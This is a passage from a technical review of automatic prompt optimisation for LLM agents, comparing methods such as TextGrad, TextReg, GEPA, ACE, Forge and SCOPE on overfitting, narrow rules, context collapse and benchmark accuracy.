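ReAPO's prompts gave better answers than GEPA's but leaked more personal information in the intermediate requests. GEPA's prompts got the higher combined score, but ReAPO's would have scored higher if the evaluator had looked only at the final answer. The paper doesn't give the same breakdown for the seed prompts, so it isn't clear whether either optimiser made the requests less private than they were with the seed prompts.

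## Narrow rules in optimised prompts, and which edits hurt reasoning

Few experiments score an agent's steps before and after its prompt is rewritten, but researchers can read the text an optimiser adds and test whether it helps on new tasks. The copied answers and file paths in earlier cases were easy to spot. Fu and colleagues study a more gradual problem, which they call prompt distributional overfitting. The prompt collects rules that each fix some training question, and then works less well on slightly different questions.

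The experiments use TextGrad and similar optimisers. At each optimisation step, one model answers three training questions with the current prompt, and a second model criticises the answers and rewrites the prompt. Each task needs a single model call, so the only intermediate steps are the working the model writes before its answer.

### Length multiplied by narrowness

Fu and colleagues' generalisation gap describes a prompt's results. A second measure, representational inefficiency, describes the prompt itself:

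inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope)

Scope is a rule's average relevance across the task's inputs. In the object-counting example, the rule to list every item has a scope near 1 and the tomato rule has a scope near 0.

Suppose a prompt starts with 200 tokens and an average scope of 0.8. Its inefficiency is 200 × (1 − 0.8) = 40. After many rewrites, it has 1,000 tokens and an average scope of 0.4, so its inefficiency is 1,000 × (1 − 0.4) = 600. Inefficiency is 15 times as high because the prompt is five times as long and one minus the average scope has tripled.

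Multiplying the two means that a long prompt scores well if all its rules are general, which seems right. But the average scope counts every rule equally, whatever its length. If the 1,000-token prompt has ten rules, adding five platitudes of ten tokens each, such as "read the question carefully", raises the average scope to 0.6. The inefficiency then falls from 600 to 420, although the prompt is no better.

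A relevant rule can also be a bad one. The rule in the GSM8K prompt that required the answer before the working applied to every question, so it had a scope of 1, but it lowered the model's score by about 60 points.

Nobody can measure scope directly, because it is an average over every input the prompt might be used with, including harder or differently worded ones that the optimiser was never given. Measuring it would also require dividing the prompt into separate rules and judging how relevant each is to each input. Fu and colleagues therefore use the formula to describe what to control, and do not calculate it for any prompt. Their experiments measure accuracy and length, which is easy to count, so their evidence about narrowness is indirect.

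### How TextReg controls the rewriting

Their own optimiser, TextReg, adds three stages to TextGrad.

1. Before the rewrite, a model sorts each piece of criticism into one of three categories: a general rule, a patch for one case, or a matter of style. TextReg keeps only the general rules and removes names and numbers from them. It also keeps a list of rules it has accepted before, with a count of how often each has come up, and it treats a frequent rule as more likely to be general.
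2. After the rewrite, TextReg compares the new prompt with the old one. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, it asks for compression. If a model judges that the rules have become narrower, it asks for broader ones. The model judges only the direction of the change, because it has no way to measure the amount.
3. At the next rewrite, the optimiser receives both the criticism of the answers and the advice about structure. If they conflict, the criticism of the answers takes priority.

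The count in the first stage is a doubtful guide to scope because it records how often the criticising model has produced the same diagnosis, and models can repeat a poor one. In the GSM8K case, the reflector kept recommending more careful reasoning and never identified the problem with the field order. A list like TextReg's would have counted each repetition as further support for that advice.

### Tests on harder versions of the same tasks

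Fu and colleagues optimised prompts for working out the order of three objects from clues, tracking three objects through a series of swaps, and solving arithmetic problems from GSM8K. They then tested the prompts on versions of the first two tasks with five and seven objects, and on two other sets of arithmetic problems, SVAMP and MultiArith. The tests used four small models from 2024, and each optimiser ran four times with different random seeds.

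These are average accuracies over the four models. The fixed prompt only asks for step-by-step reasoning. REVOLVE is a variant of TextGrad that tracks how answers change between steps.

| | Fixed prompt | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextGrad with extra calls | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, 5 objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
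| Tracking, 5 objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 58.8 | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| SVAMP | 87.4 | 84.5 | 86.2 | – | 87.0 |
| MultiArith | 95.6 | 93.3 | 95.3 | – | 95.7 |

TextGrad's prompts did worse than the fixed prompt on the ordering and arithmetic tests but better on tracking. The losses on ordering fit the pattern of harmful overfitting, since accuracy on held-out three-object questions rose from 91.0% to 92.2%. On tracking, TextGrad raised accuracy with three objects from 84.5% to 89.8%, and much of that improvement carried over to the harder versions.

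TextReg's largest gain over TextGrad was 11.8 points, on ordering five objects with Phi-3.5 Mini. TextGrad scored 46.1% there and TextReg 57.9%, but the fixed prompt scored 57.0%, so TextReg mostly avoided damage that TextGrad had done. Its largest gain over REVOLVE was 16.5 points, on ordering seven objects with the same model, where it beat the fixed prompt by 4.7 points. TextReg's clearest improvement over the fixed prompt was about 12 points on tracking, and it showed no improvement on the arithmetic tests.

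TextReg also makes about twice as many model calls as TextGrad. When Fu and colleagues let TextGrad use a similar number of calls to choose the best of eight rewrites at each step, TextReg's average lead on the four object tests shrank from 7.0 points to 2.3. With seven objects to track, the lead was half a point. Much of the original lead therefore seems to come from extra computation, though TextReg stayed ahead on all four tests.

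The prompts also moved to new models as well as new tasks, which complicates the results. Qwen2.5 7B answered the questions during optimisation but was not one of the four test models. Fu and colleagues checked this by using Llama 3 8B for both optimisation and testing. On tracking seven objects, TextGrad's score rose from 38.0% to 47.6%, and TextReg's lead fell from 10.3 points to 3.2. In that case, most of what looked like overfitting to three objects was a poor fit between the prompt and a different model.

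### Longer prompts and narrower prompts

Prompt length explains only part of the results. TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351 over 12 steps. Their average accuracy on seven-object questions, measured on two of the models, was 42.0% at the start, 43.2% when the prompts had reached 289 tokens, and 39.8% at the end. TextReg's prompts reached 160 tokens and scored 47.0%. REVOLVE's prompts were shorter, at 131 tokens, but scored 43.9%.

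TextGrad with a simple length penalty averaged 55.5% on the four object tests, compared with 53.3% for ordinary TextGrad and 60.2% for TextReg. Something besides shorter prompts therefore helped TextReg, and broader rules are a plausible explanation.

Removing any one of TextReg's three stages lowered average accuracy on the harder tasks for all four models. The effects on the original three-object tasks were more varied. Removing the comparison of old and new prompts raised average accuracy there from 88.8% to 90.1%, which would be expected if that stage gives up some fit to the training tasks for better transfer. Removing the filter on criticism lowered it to 85.8%, about two points below the accuracy of the starting prompts, so unfiltered criticism seems to have done harm even on familiar questions.

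Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, looked for overfitting to the training questions and did not find it. They ran a TextGrad-style optimiser on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 100 steps, going through the same 30 training questions ten times. Accuracy on those questions was about the same after ten passes as after one. When they gave the optimiser consistently wrong answers, it did not learn them, and test accuracy did not fall significantly. They think the optimiser mostly learns about format and general approach, and seldom uses the details of any one question.

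This is good evidence against memorisation in that setting, but it doesn't contradict Fu and colleagues, because the test questions were similar to the training questions. The result differs from that for the research agent, for which GEPA wrote an answer key. By default, GEPA instructs the reflector to record niche facts, which may explain much of the difference.

### A broad rule that was false

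Making rules broader is also risky, because a broad rule can be wrong in some cases and still raise the score. One of Melcer and colleagues' tasks was a logic puzzle about who is lying, in which the right answer for a person is occasionally "unknown". The model gave that answer far too often. One of the best prompts contained the rule that these puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers", which raised the score because puzzles with an unknown answer are rare.

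The rule came from a single batch in which the model answered "unknown" to every puzzle. A second model, acting as critic without access to the correct answers, wrongly claimed that one of the puzzles had a complete solution. The optimiser then generalised this mistake to all such puzzles.

Melcer and colleagues tested each of the prompt's eight sections alone, then the prompt with each section removed in turn, to find out which part mattered. The section containing the false rule had the clearest effect. Most of the earlier cases lack this kind of deletion test.

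The rule looks excellent by Fu and colleagues' measure because it applies to every puzzle, and TextReg's filter would probably have accepted it as a general correction. But it pushes the model to invent a solution when a puzzle has none, and this doesn't show up in the overall score as long as such puzzles are rare. Checking the working on only those puzzles would show whether the model now makes unjustified deductions. An accurate rule, to try several approaches before concluding "unknown", raised the score less because the model still often gave up early.

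### About 20,000 recorded prompt changes

Case studies can't show which kinds of edit usually help. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) looks for patterns in the logs of past optimisation runs. It uses 2,095 comparisons from MIPROv2 and 17,708 from TextGrad and GEPA, covering five models and 11 benchmarks. Each comparison records the change in accuracy between two successive prompts on a fixed set of questions.

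For the main analysis, GPT-4o rated each MIPROv2 prompt from 1 to 10 on features such as clarity, redundant material and self-monitoring (including instructions to check one's reasoning). Gong and Wen then tested whether accuracy changed more when a feature's rating rose than when it didn't.

A plain comparison would be misleading, because the edit an optimiser makes may depend on how well the current prompt is doing. In this invented example, self-checks have no effect at all, but the optimiser adds them mostly to weak prompts, which have more room to improve:

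| | Edits that add self-checks | Other edits | Average gain from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prompts | 80 | 20 | 6 points |
| Strong prompts | 20 | 80 | 1 point |

The edits that add self-checks gain (80 × 6 + 20 × 1) / 100 = 5 points on average and the others gain 2, so self-checks appear to add 3 points.

The correction is to weight each edit by one over the probability of its type, given the state of the earlier prompt. A self-check added to a weak prompt had a probability of 0.8, so its weight is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. One added to a strong prompt had a probability of 0.2, so its weight is 5. After weighting, weak and strong prompts count equally for both types of edit, and the false advantage disappears because both averages are 3.5 points.

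Gong and Wen estimated these probabilities from the earlier prompt's length, number of worked examples and room for improvement, along with the model, dataset, optimiser and step. The adjustment changed their estimates by 1.8 points on average.

They tested 12 features in five groups of tasks, which makes 60 tests. With that many, about three should pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. Eleven did, but only two survived a correction that limits the expected share of false findings. A separate analysis searched the inserted text for set phrases, and two more associations survived there:

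| Edit | Tasks | Associated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More redundant material | Sequential | −6.0 points |
| More self-monitoring | Sequential | +6.2 points |
| Phrases such as "make sure to" and "do not" | Maths | −10.3 points |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |

### How far to trust these associations

The "sequential" results come from a single dataset, in which the model joins the last letters of several words, so leaving out one dataset at a time can't test whether they are stable. The paper describes the redundancy result as stable under this test, but the checks it lists for that feature compare commonsense tasks with maths tasks.

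The redundancy result is also complicated by prompt length, because accuracy changes on the same dataset were 9.7 points better for edits that lengthened the prompt than for other edits. Useful additions might help while redundant ones hurt, but GPT-4o's ratings may also be unreliable, since only 7 of the 19 correlations that Gong and Wen expected between the ratings and simple text counts held up. The self-monitoring result has better support, since edits that added words about reasoning were also associated with gains on this dataset.

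The maths result is large but fragile. The models already averaged 97% accuracy on these problems, so an edit could lower accuracy far more than it could raise it. Gong and Wen argue that this hardly matters, because room for improvement was only weakly correlated with gains (0.047). But that correlation covers all the tasks, most of which started well below 97%, so it is weak evidence about maths.

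Almost all of the maths loss also comes from one dataset. Without adjustment, "make sure to" phrases were associated with a loss of 27.7 points on MultiArith, based on 64 edits, but only 1.9 points on GSM8K, based on 14. MultiArith problems are very easy, so a loss that large could well mean that some prompts led to missing or badly formatted answers. Reading the failed outputs would show whether the arithmetic had also got worse.

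The brevity result is the most relevant to damaged reasoning. Asking for brevity lowered scores on both logic datasets, by 9.9 points on evaluating true-or-false expressions and 7.1 on following a series of coin flips. Both tasks need several steps, and Gong and Wen suggest that asking for brevity makes the model skip some of them. If so, the loss should be larger for GPT-4o than for DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it replies. Separating the results by model would test this.

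Even the adjusted figures do not measure what an edit does, because the weights can correct only for things the researchers recorded. An optimiser may insert "make sure to" in response to a failure they did not record. Different edits also often occur in the same comparison. Phrases about step-by-step reasoning and phrases such as "make sure to" appeared together in 24% of the comparisons.

Gong and Wen found that, in the logs, adding phrases about step-by-step reasoning was associated with slightly worse maths results. But when they added a structured request for step-by-step reasoning to a small model's prompt, its score on 25 GSM8K problems rose from 28% to 60%.

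The main analysis is also limited for our purposes because it studies MIPROv2, which searches through combinations of instructions and worked examples, so each prompt isn't necessarily a revision of the previous one. Gong and Wen used the TextGrad and GEPA logs only to check whether simple text counts pointed in the same direction, without the full adjustment.

Experiments that deliberately add the text avoid most of these problems. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes such a design, with five versions of a prompt. One appends generic rules to the task, and another adds general guidance that explicitly preserves the required format. The paper's checks cover the finished output, such as whether it is valid JSON, so testing for damaged reasoning would also require grading the intermediate steps.

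### Maths heuristics on AIME

An optimiser can run such tests itself. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed search procedure with an agent that decides what to test, when to return to an earlier prompt and which prompt to submit. The agent can read the full working on training problems but sees only the average score on validation problems. It also keeps a file of lessons for later use.

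In one run, the agent optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 mini on competition maths, using 45 AIME problems for training and 45 for validation. It added heuristics such as a way to factor a polynomial that takes the same value at two points. Training accuracy rose from 60% to 66.7%, but validation accuracy was 50.2%, slightly below the starting prompt's 51.1%. The agent recorded that "domain-specific additions hurt validation generalization even when they help train" and spent the rest of the run simplifying its prompts.

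The caution was reasonable but rested on little evidence. The training gain was three problems out of 45. GPT-4.1 mini attempted each validation problem five times, so the drop from 51.1% to 50.2% was two answers out of 225. The heuristics probably did little on new problems, and these figures can't show that they did harm. Mitra and Mahmud found a similar pattern with the same model on AIME. Validation accuracy rose by 6.2 points, or two problems, and test accuracy fell by 3.3 points, or one problem.

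The agent didn't remove all the heuristics it had blamed either. Its final prompt still lists standard techniques and includes the advice about polynomials. With that prompt, 52.0% of test attempts were correct, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score and 46.0% for the starting prompt.

GEPA's prompt for the same task was much narrower. It included facts from single problems, such as the "928 valid colorings" of a 12-sided figure, which are useless on any other question. Li and colleagues report that GEPA still averaged 50.7%, above the starting prompt's score. On Terminal-Bench, GEPA also wrote narrow advice, named after training tasks, yet the average score on 45 held-out tasks rose from 35.6% to 42.2%. The narrow material may have reduced these gains.

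The agent's notes also describe how some edits changed the model's intermediate reasoning. One AIME prompt led the model to cite "known answers" and use decimal approximations where the problem needed exact values. Validation accuracy fell to 48.9%. The agent added a rule against citing known answers and confirmed from the outputs that the model had stopped doing so.

On GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction to verify the answer led the model to recalculate a correct answer of 40 by different logic and change it to 80. The agent reworded the instruction to require the model to identify a specific error before changing its answer. Validation accuracy rose from 90.6% to 90.8%, a difference of one question in 500. Accuracy was 88.0% with another wording, which told the model to trust its work unless it could point to a specific error. Counting how often each version of the check turned right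 answers wrong and wrong answers right would measure its effect on the reasoning much better than the final score does.

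## Rewriting from a few runs or from the whole record

Many of the narrow rules in the earlier prompts came from rewrites based on a handful of traces. With so few traces, the reflector may treat an accident in one run as a general problem. Reading more traces at once should make this less likely. The rewrite may also discard lessons from earlier runs, leaving a prompt that fits only the latest ones. Preserving old text should help keep those lessons.

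GEPA's prompts mostly show the first fault. GEPA's reflector reads recent traces at each step, but the terminal agent's and the research agent's prompts both kept narrow material from their first rewrites, so they still reflect some of the oldest traces.

### Context collapse and brevity bias

The clearest example of lost lessons comes from a different method, Dynamic Cheatsheet. It gives an agent a running document of strategies and code, and a model rewrites the whole document after each task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tested it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to do everyday chores in simulated apps such as email. At step 60 the document had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no document.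 Zhang and colleagues call this sudden loss context collapse.

The document lost a drastic amount of text, but the effect on accuracy is less certain. On AppWorld's 168 ordinary test tasks, those percentages would mean 112, 96 and 107 solved tasks. An agent with a nearly empty document should perform about as well as one with no document, so part of the fall below 63.7% may be chance. The example is also a single event, and in the main comparison Dynamic Cheatsheet finished at 65.5% on the ordinary tasks, slightly above the agent without a document.

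GEPA has some protection against collapse, because a rewrite that lost most of a useful prompt would probably fail the minibatch test. Even if it passed, the parent prompt would stay in the pool. Dynamic Cheatsheet replaces its document without such a test.

Brevity bias is a more gradual problem, in which repeated optimisation drifts towards short, generic prompts. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on generating software tests, where iterative methods kept producing near-identical instructions such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". They suggest GEPA has the same bias because its developers present short prompts as a strength.

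GEPA's prompts in the earlier cases don't fit this description well, since most of them grew far longer than their seeds. A prompt can also be too specific about one task and still omit details that many tasks need. Zhang and colleagues print an optimised AppWorld prompt, apparently GEPA's, whose advice on organising files by date includes moving files from March to a folder for Rome and files from April to one for Santorini. These instructions presumably come from a single training task.

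### Adding entries instead of rewriting

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called ACE, which replaces the single block of text with a list of separate entries. Each entry holds one strategy, fact or common mistake, along with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or misled the agent. ACE updates the list in three steps:

1. The agent attempts a task with the current list and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
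2. A reflector reads the trace and draws lessons from it.
3. A third model call, the curator, writes new entries only. Ordinary code adds them to the list and removes near-duplicates.

No model rewrites the whole list, so no single step can erase it. These are the test results with DeepSeek-V3.1. The FiNER task is to label figures in company filings, and the Formula task is to do calculations with financial concepts.

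| | AppWorld, ordinary tasks | AppWorld, harder tasks | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 63.7% | 41.5% | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| GEPA | 64.9% | 46.0% | 73.5% | 71.5% |
| ACE | 76.2% | 57.3% | 78.3% | 85.5% |

ACE's lead over GEPA varies widely. On medical diagnosis, ACE raised accuracy from 75.2% to 90.2%, while GEPA reached 76.4%. On writing database queries, the two were within a point. With GPT-5.1 on the ordinary AppWorld tasks, ACE scored 66.7% and GEPA 64.3%, a difference of four tasks.

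On AppWorld, Zhang and colleagues compared the usual version of ACE, which adds to the prompt, with one that rewrites the whole prompt at every step. The usual version scored 76.2% on the ordinary tasks and the rewriting version scored 67.3%, a difference of 15 tasks. ACE reads one trace per update, fewer than the three in GEPA's usual minibatch. Reading few traces at a time therefore doesn't have to harm a prompt, provided that later updates preserve what was learned from earlier traces. The comparison seems to involve one run of each version, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

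A list also limits the damage from one bad lesson. On FiNER, Zhang and colleagues replaced reflections with deliberately harmful ones. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.1% when they did this at every fifth step, and to 66.7%, lower than with no list, when they did it at every step.

Ordinary errors can accumulate in the same way when feedback is poor, so preserving every lesson helps only if most of them are right. When ACE updated its list during the FiNER test without the correct answers, accuracy was 67.3%, again below the original prompt's 70.7%.

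### The cost of a growing list

A longer list makes each task more expensive to run. On AppWorld, the agent read about 366,000 input tokens per task with ACE's list and 169,000 with GEPA's prompt. Much of that text repeats from call to call, and model providers charge less for text they have recently processed. In a test with GPT-5.1, 92% of ACE's input qualified for the discount, which cut input costs by 83%. Even with the discount, the agent still has to find the few entries in the list that matter for its current task.

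Building the list takes 39 million input tokens for a single pass through the training tasks, compared with 204 million for running GEPA. The best results allowed up to five passes, and five would use about as many tokens as GEPA. A single pass averaged 56.8% over AppWorld's four measures, compared with 59.4% for the full method and 46.4% for GEPA.

The list may not need to be very long. On FiNER, Zhang and colleagues measured 78.6% accuracy with the list capped at 10,000 tokens and 78.3% with it capped at 100,000. They expect tasks such as HotpotQA to work better with a few concise instructions. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that a later method, which adjusts the length to the task (from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens), got better results than ACE with fewer tokens.

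### One pass over every trace

The opposite approach gives the reflector all the evidence at once. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) put every training trace in a file and asked Claude Code, a coding agent, to analyse the traces and write a set of instructions. They used no validation set and no further runs of the agent that produced the traces.

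The coding agent wrote programs to count things across all the traces, then read the runs that looked most informative. It found, for example, that the traced agent had called the same tool 284 times and that 123 of those calls were exact duplicates. It also found that the traced agent had invented an argument when looking up a customer's identity in 16 of 50 runs.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), customer service for a shop and a telecoms company (τ²-bench), and spreadsheet editing. The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off. GEPA used the same training tasks and, in a second comparison, also had a separate validation set.

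| | Original prompt | One pass over all traces | GEPA, training tasks only | GEPA, separate validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 56.7% | 83.3% | 74.0% | not rerun |
| Retail service | 32.5% | 40.0% | 39.2% | 46.7% |
| Telecoms service | 19.2% | 39.2% | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Spreadsheets | 39.3% | 51.3% | 60.7% | 56.7% |

With only the training tasks, the single pass beat GEPA on three of the four benchmarks and SkillOpt on all four. Its retail win over GEPA, 40.0% to 39.2%, is effectively a tie, because the test had 40 tasks, each run three times, and the difference is one run out of 120. Most of the overall lead comes from the telecoms tasks.

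### Whether the comparison handicapped GEPA

Singh and colleagues fixed the set of tasks in the first comparison. They say every optimiser had the same fixed traces, but that isn't quite right, because GEPA ran the agent up to about 120 times during its search and so collected new traces.

Two other restrictions mattered more. GEPA used the same tasks for training and for choosing among candidates, which its own developers warn against. It also had only 120 runs, whereas Agrawal and colleagues gave it 6,438 on HotpotQA. Scoring the original prompt on all 50 telecoms tasks used 50 of those runs. If the minibatches had the default three tasks, each accepted rewrite would need 6 runs for the minibatch test and 50 for full scoring. The remaining 70 runs would allow one accepted rewrite, or two if scoring the second went over the limit.

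The separate validation set removed the first restriction, with mixed results. GEPA improved by 7.5 points on retail and overtook the single pass, but it did slightly worse on the other two benchmarks. With the household result counted as unchanged, its average gain over all four benchmarks rose only from 10.9 points to 11.4, compared with about 16.5 for the single pass.

The small budget is a stronger objection. When Singh and colleagues doubled it on the telecoms tasks, GEPA returned the same prompt. This suggests that a modest increase would not have helped there, but 240 runs is still a short search. GEPA probably lost its lead on retail because of the restrictions, but they don't obviously explain its failure on telecoms.

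Singh and colleagues attribute the telecoms result partly to overfitting, because GEPA selected its prompt using the same tasks it had learned from. The evidence for this is thin, since GEPA's prompt passed 21 of 120 test runs compared with 23 for the original, and using a separate validation set didn't help. GEPA seems to have missed the main problems rather than overfitted to the training tasks.

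### What a wider view adds

One of those missed problems appears in a test task where a customer has no phone service because of both a wrong phone setting and an unpaid bill. The agent never called the payment tool in the 50 training runs. All three optimisers wrote a rule about the phone setting, but only the single pass wrote one about the bill, and the agent solved the task only with that prompt.

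A missing action is easy to overlook in one trace, because the agent leaves out many actions on every task. A tool that goes unused in 50 runs is much easier to notice.

The benefit is less clear for errors that do appear in individual traces. Singh and colleagues argue that reading one minibatch would not reliably reveal the invented customer details, which occurred in 16 of 50 runs, or 32%. The chance that three random traces contain at least one example is

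1 − 0.68³ = 69%

so GEPA's reflector would often see the error. But the chance of seeing it at least twice is

3 × 0.32² × 0.68 + 0.32³ = 24%

and a second example is what separates a pattern from an accident. A reflector with three traces usually has to guess which of the two it is looking at.

The experiment doesn't isolate this benefit, because the coding agent also made an average of 34 tool calls before it finished, while GEPA's reflector normally writes a new prompt in one response. Giving the same coding agent only three traces would show how much the wider view contributed.

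A weakness of the single pass is that nothing tests the instructions before the agent uses them. Singh and colleagues repeated the process three times on each benchmark. The three versions scored similarly on most benchmarks, but their scores on telecoms had a standard deviation of 8 points. The instructions also include statistics from past runs, such as the 16 of 50, which contain no information about the agent's current task.

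The cost advantage over GEPA is small. The four sets of instructions cost $6.40 to produce, not counting the original runs, compared with $8.40 for GEPA and $142.50 for SkillOpt.

### Forge's record of recurring failures

An optimiser can keep a record of failures and still rewrite from minibatches. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) describes one such method, Forge, whose search closely resembles GEPA's. After each imperfect run, a model classifies the failure as a recorded type or a new one.

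In one AppWorld run, the agent had to follow every classical artist with at least 16 followers. It followed five and missed a sixth because it read only the first page of results. Later, it accepted two of ten payment requests for the same reason. Forge recorded both mistakes under "incomplete paginated search". The description mentions neither music nor payments, so it can apply to any app that divides its results into pages.

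Forge doesn't pass this record to the reflector. It uses the record to write new training tasks when the best validation score has stopped improving. For each type of failure, it writes four kinds of task:

- A positive task needs the same correction in a new setting.
- A negative task looks similar but doesn't need the correction.
- A boundary task changes the one condition that decides whether the correction applies.
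- A stress task needs the correction but adds distractions.

One HotpotQA run shows why the negative and boundary tasks matter. The agent correctly identified an actor as Michael J. Fox, but the dataset's answer was "Michael Andrew Fox". A reflector that read only this trace might write a rule to always give a person's full legal name. Forge's negative task is to give the professional name of someone born Caryn Elaine Johnson, and the rule would fail because the right answer is "Whoopi Goldberg". A separate agent checks each new task before Forge adds it to the training set. This agent runs on the same model as the agent that writes the tasks.

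These are the average test scores over eight benchmarks:

| | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 55.7 | 36.9 |
| GEPA | 65.3 | 45.6 |
| ACE | 67.3 | 43.8 |
| Forge | 72.2 | 51.0 |

The comparison is also an independent test of ACE. ACE's lead over GEPA was small with the larger model and disappeared with the smaller one. On AppWorld with Qwen3 8B, ACE scored 37.9%, below the original prompt's 39.3%. Weak models may have more trouble writing or using a list of detailed lessons.

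Yuan and Qian also added Forge's parts one at a time, using the larger model. The search alone averaged 64.2. Adding new tasks based on randomly chosen training examples lowered this to 62.4, while adding tasks based on recorded failures raised it to 68.2. Using the four kinds of task raised it to 72.2. More training data therefore improved the prompts only when it tested weaknesses the agent had shown.

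Forge's reflector also has instructions not to overfit "to one entity, one answer, one benchmark item" and to leave the agent room to reason before its final answer. With these instructions, the search alone scored about the same as GEPA, so they had no obvious benefit by themselves.

The new tasks helped other optimisers too. With the same budget as before, GEPA's score rose from 66% to 75% on HotpotQA, from 68% to 74% on FiNER and from 50% to 55% on a legal task. Each test had only 100 questions and the optimisers ran with one random seed, so any one of these gains could be due to chance. But scores rose in all nine combinations of three optimisers and three tasks.

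Forge still favours recent failures in one respect. It clears the active record after each batch of new tasks, so that the next batch targets the agent's current weaknesses. The tasks stay in the training set, so Forge continues to test later prompts on old problems.

### Comparing a failure with a success

A single failed trace contains many details, and the reflector has to guess which one caused the failure. *ContraPrompt* (Rishav, Pujari and Rastogi, 2026) narrows the choice by comparing two attempts at the same question. The model gets up to three attempts, with a hint after each failure. If a later attempt succeeds, another model compares the failed and successful reasoning and writes a rule about what changed.

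Both runs involve the same names, facts and question, so they can't explain why one run failed and the other succeeded. The rule should therefore describe a difference in approach. ContraPrompt then arranges its rules in a small decision tree, so a rule about yes-or-no questions, for example, applies only to those questions.

With Claude Haiku 4.5 and a single prompted step, these were the test scores:

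| | Original prompt | GEPA | ContraPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.0 | 39.8 | 48.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 63.3 | 67.3 | 74.5 |
| Privacy-law violations in app code (GDPR-Bench) | 10.1 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 26.1 | 87.6 | 88.3 |

The lead on HotpotQA is large. The 7-point lead on the science test is only seven questions out of 98, and the lead on the reasoning tasks is four out of 540.

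Removing the paired runs lowered scores by an average of 16% in relative terms. Keeping the pairs but showing the model only the final answers, not the reasoning, lowered scores by the same amount. Rishav and colleagues conclude that the useful information is in the intermediate reasoning. That is plausible, but the rules they print for HotpotQA are all about wording the final answer, such as leaving out prefixes and giving only a name. A model should be able to learn those rules from the answers alone. Sorting the full set of rules into those about wording and those about reasoning would help explain the result.

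The comparison is also flawed, as Rishav and colleagues acknowledge, because only the successful attempt had a hint. A rule may therefore describe the model's response to the hint. Even without hints, the model's answers vary between attempts, so a single pair can differ by chance in ways unrelated to success. Pairing makes a rule less likely to copy facts from a question, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule is right.

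### Removing irrelevant steps

Long traces make the guess harder, because most steps may have nothing to do with the failure. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with STRACE, a method that groups similar failures and keeps a few from each group. It then works backwards from the visible error, keeping only the steps that could have influenced it. For example, a program may crash at step 50 because it received a bad value from the planner at step 5. A reflector that read only the end of the trace would miss this.

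On a benchmark for proving Rust programs correct, STRACE raised the success rate from 42.5% to 58.5%, while GEPA raised it to 47.2%. STRACE also selects which module's prompt to change, so these results don't show how much of its lead came from cleaner traces.

### Changing the prompt during a run

*SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) is the design most exposed to recency because it changes the agent's prompt during a run. Whenever the agent hits an error or completes part of the task, a model reads the latest step and writes a guideline of one to three lines, which goes into the prompt. The guideline isn't tested first, so a wrong diagnosis at step 5 can mislead the agent soon afterwards.

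Acting this quickly means a lesson can still help with the task it came from. In the logs of an ordinary agent, Pei and colleagues found more than 70 cases in which the agent misused a tool even though the error message listed the valid options.

SCOPE limits how long most guidelines last. A model classifies each one as either specific to the current task or useful in general. SCOPE would drop "This dataset has missing values in column X" when the task ends but could keep "Always validate inputs". It keeps a guideline after the task only if the model's confidence is at least 0.85, and it merges or removes some when any category has more than ten. These decisions all rest on a model's judgement of the guideline and, like TextReg's count of repeated rules, don't measure whether the guideline helps.

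On 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work, Pei and colleagues report a rise from 32.7% to 57.0%. The higher figure counts a task as solved if either of two separately evolving prompts solved it. Alone, the prompt that favoured efficiency scored 44.8% and the one that favoured thoroughness scored 46.1%. They say that every method had two attempts, so the comparison may be fair, but someone running a single agent should expect the lower figures. Those are still good results, since the thorough prompt solved 76 tasks and the original agent solved 54.

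Adding guidelines without any of the safeguards raised solved tasks from 54 to 62, so even then they seem to have done more good than harm. Separating temporary guidelines from lasting ones raised the total to 68, choosing the better of two proposed guidelines raised it to 73, and merging and pruning raised it to 76. None of the individual gains is large enough to rule out chance, so the value of separating temporary guidelines from lasting ones is uncertain.

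Pei and colleagues also counted errors during the runs, a rough measure of the agent's intermediate steps. The original agent made 1,714 errors. With guidelines in the system prompt, it made 1,461 and solved 46.1% of tasks. With the same kind of guidelines in the user's message, it made only 1,000 errors but solved 41.2% of tasks. Pei and colleagues suggest that the agent followed the guidelines in the user's message too strictly and stopped before it had explored enough. The gap in solved tasks is only eight, so it may be chance, but a low error count doesn't guarantee a good search.

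A hasty guideline can affect the most later steps on the hardest GAIA tasks. The original agent solved six of these 26 tasks, the agent with the efficient prompt solved seven, and the agent with the thorough prompt solved three, even though the thorough prompt had the higher overall score. With so few tasks, this is only weak evidence that guidelines written during a run can hurt performance on long tasks while the average score rises.
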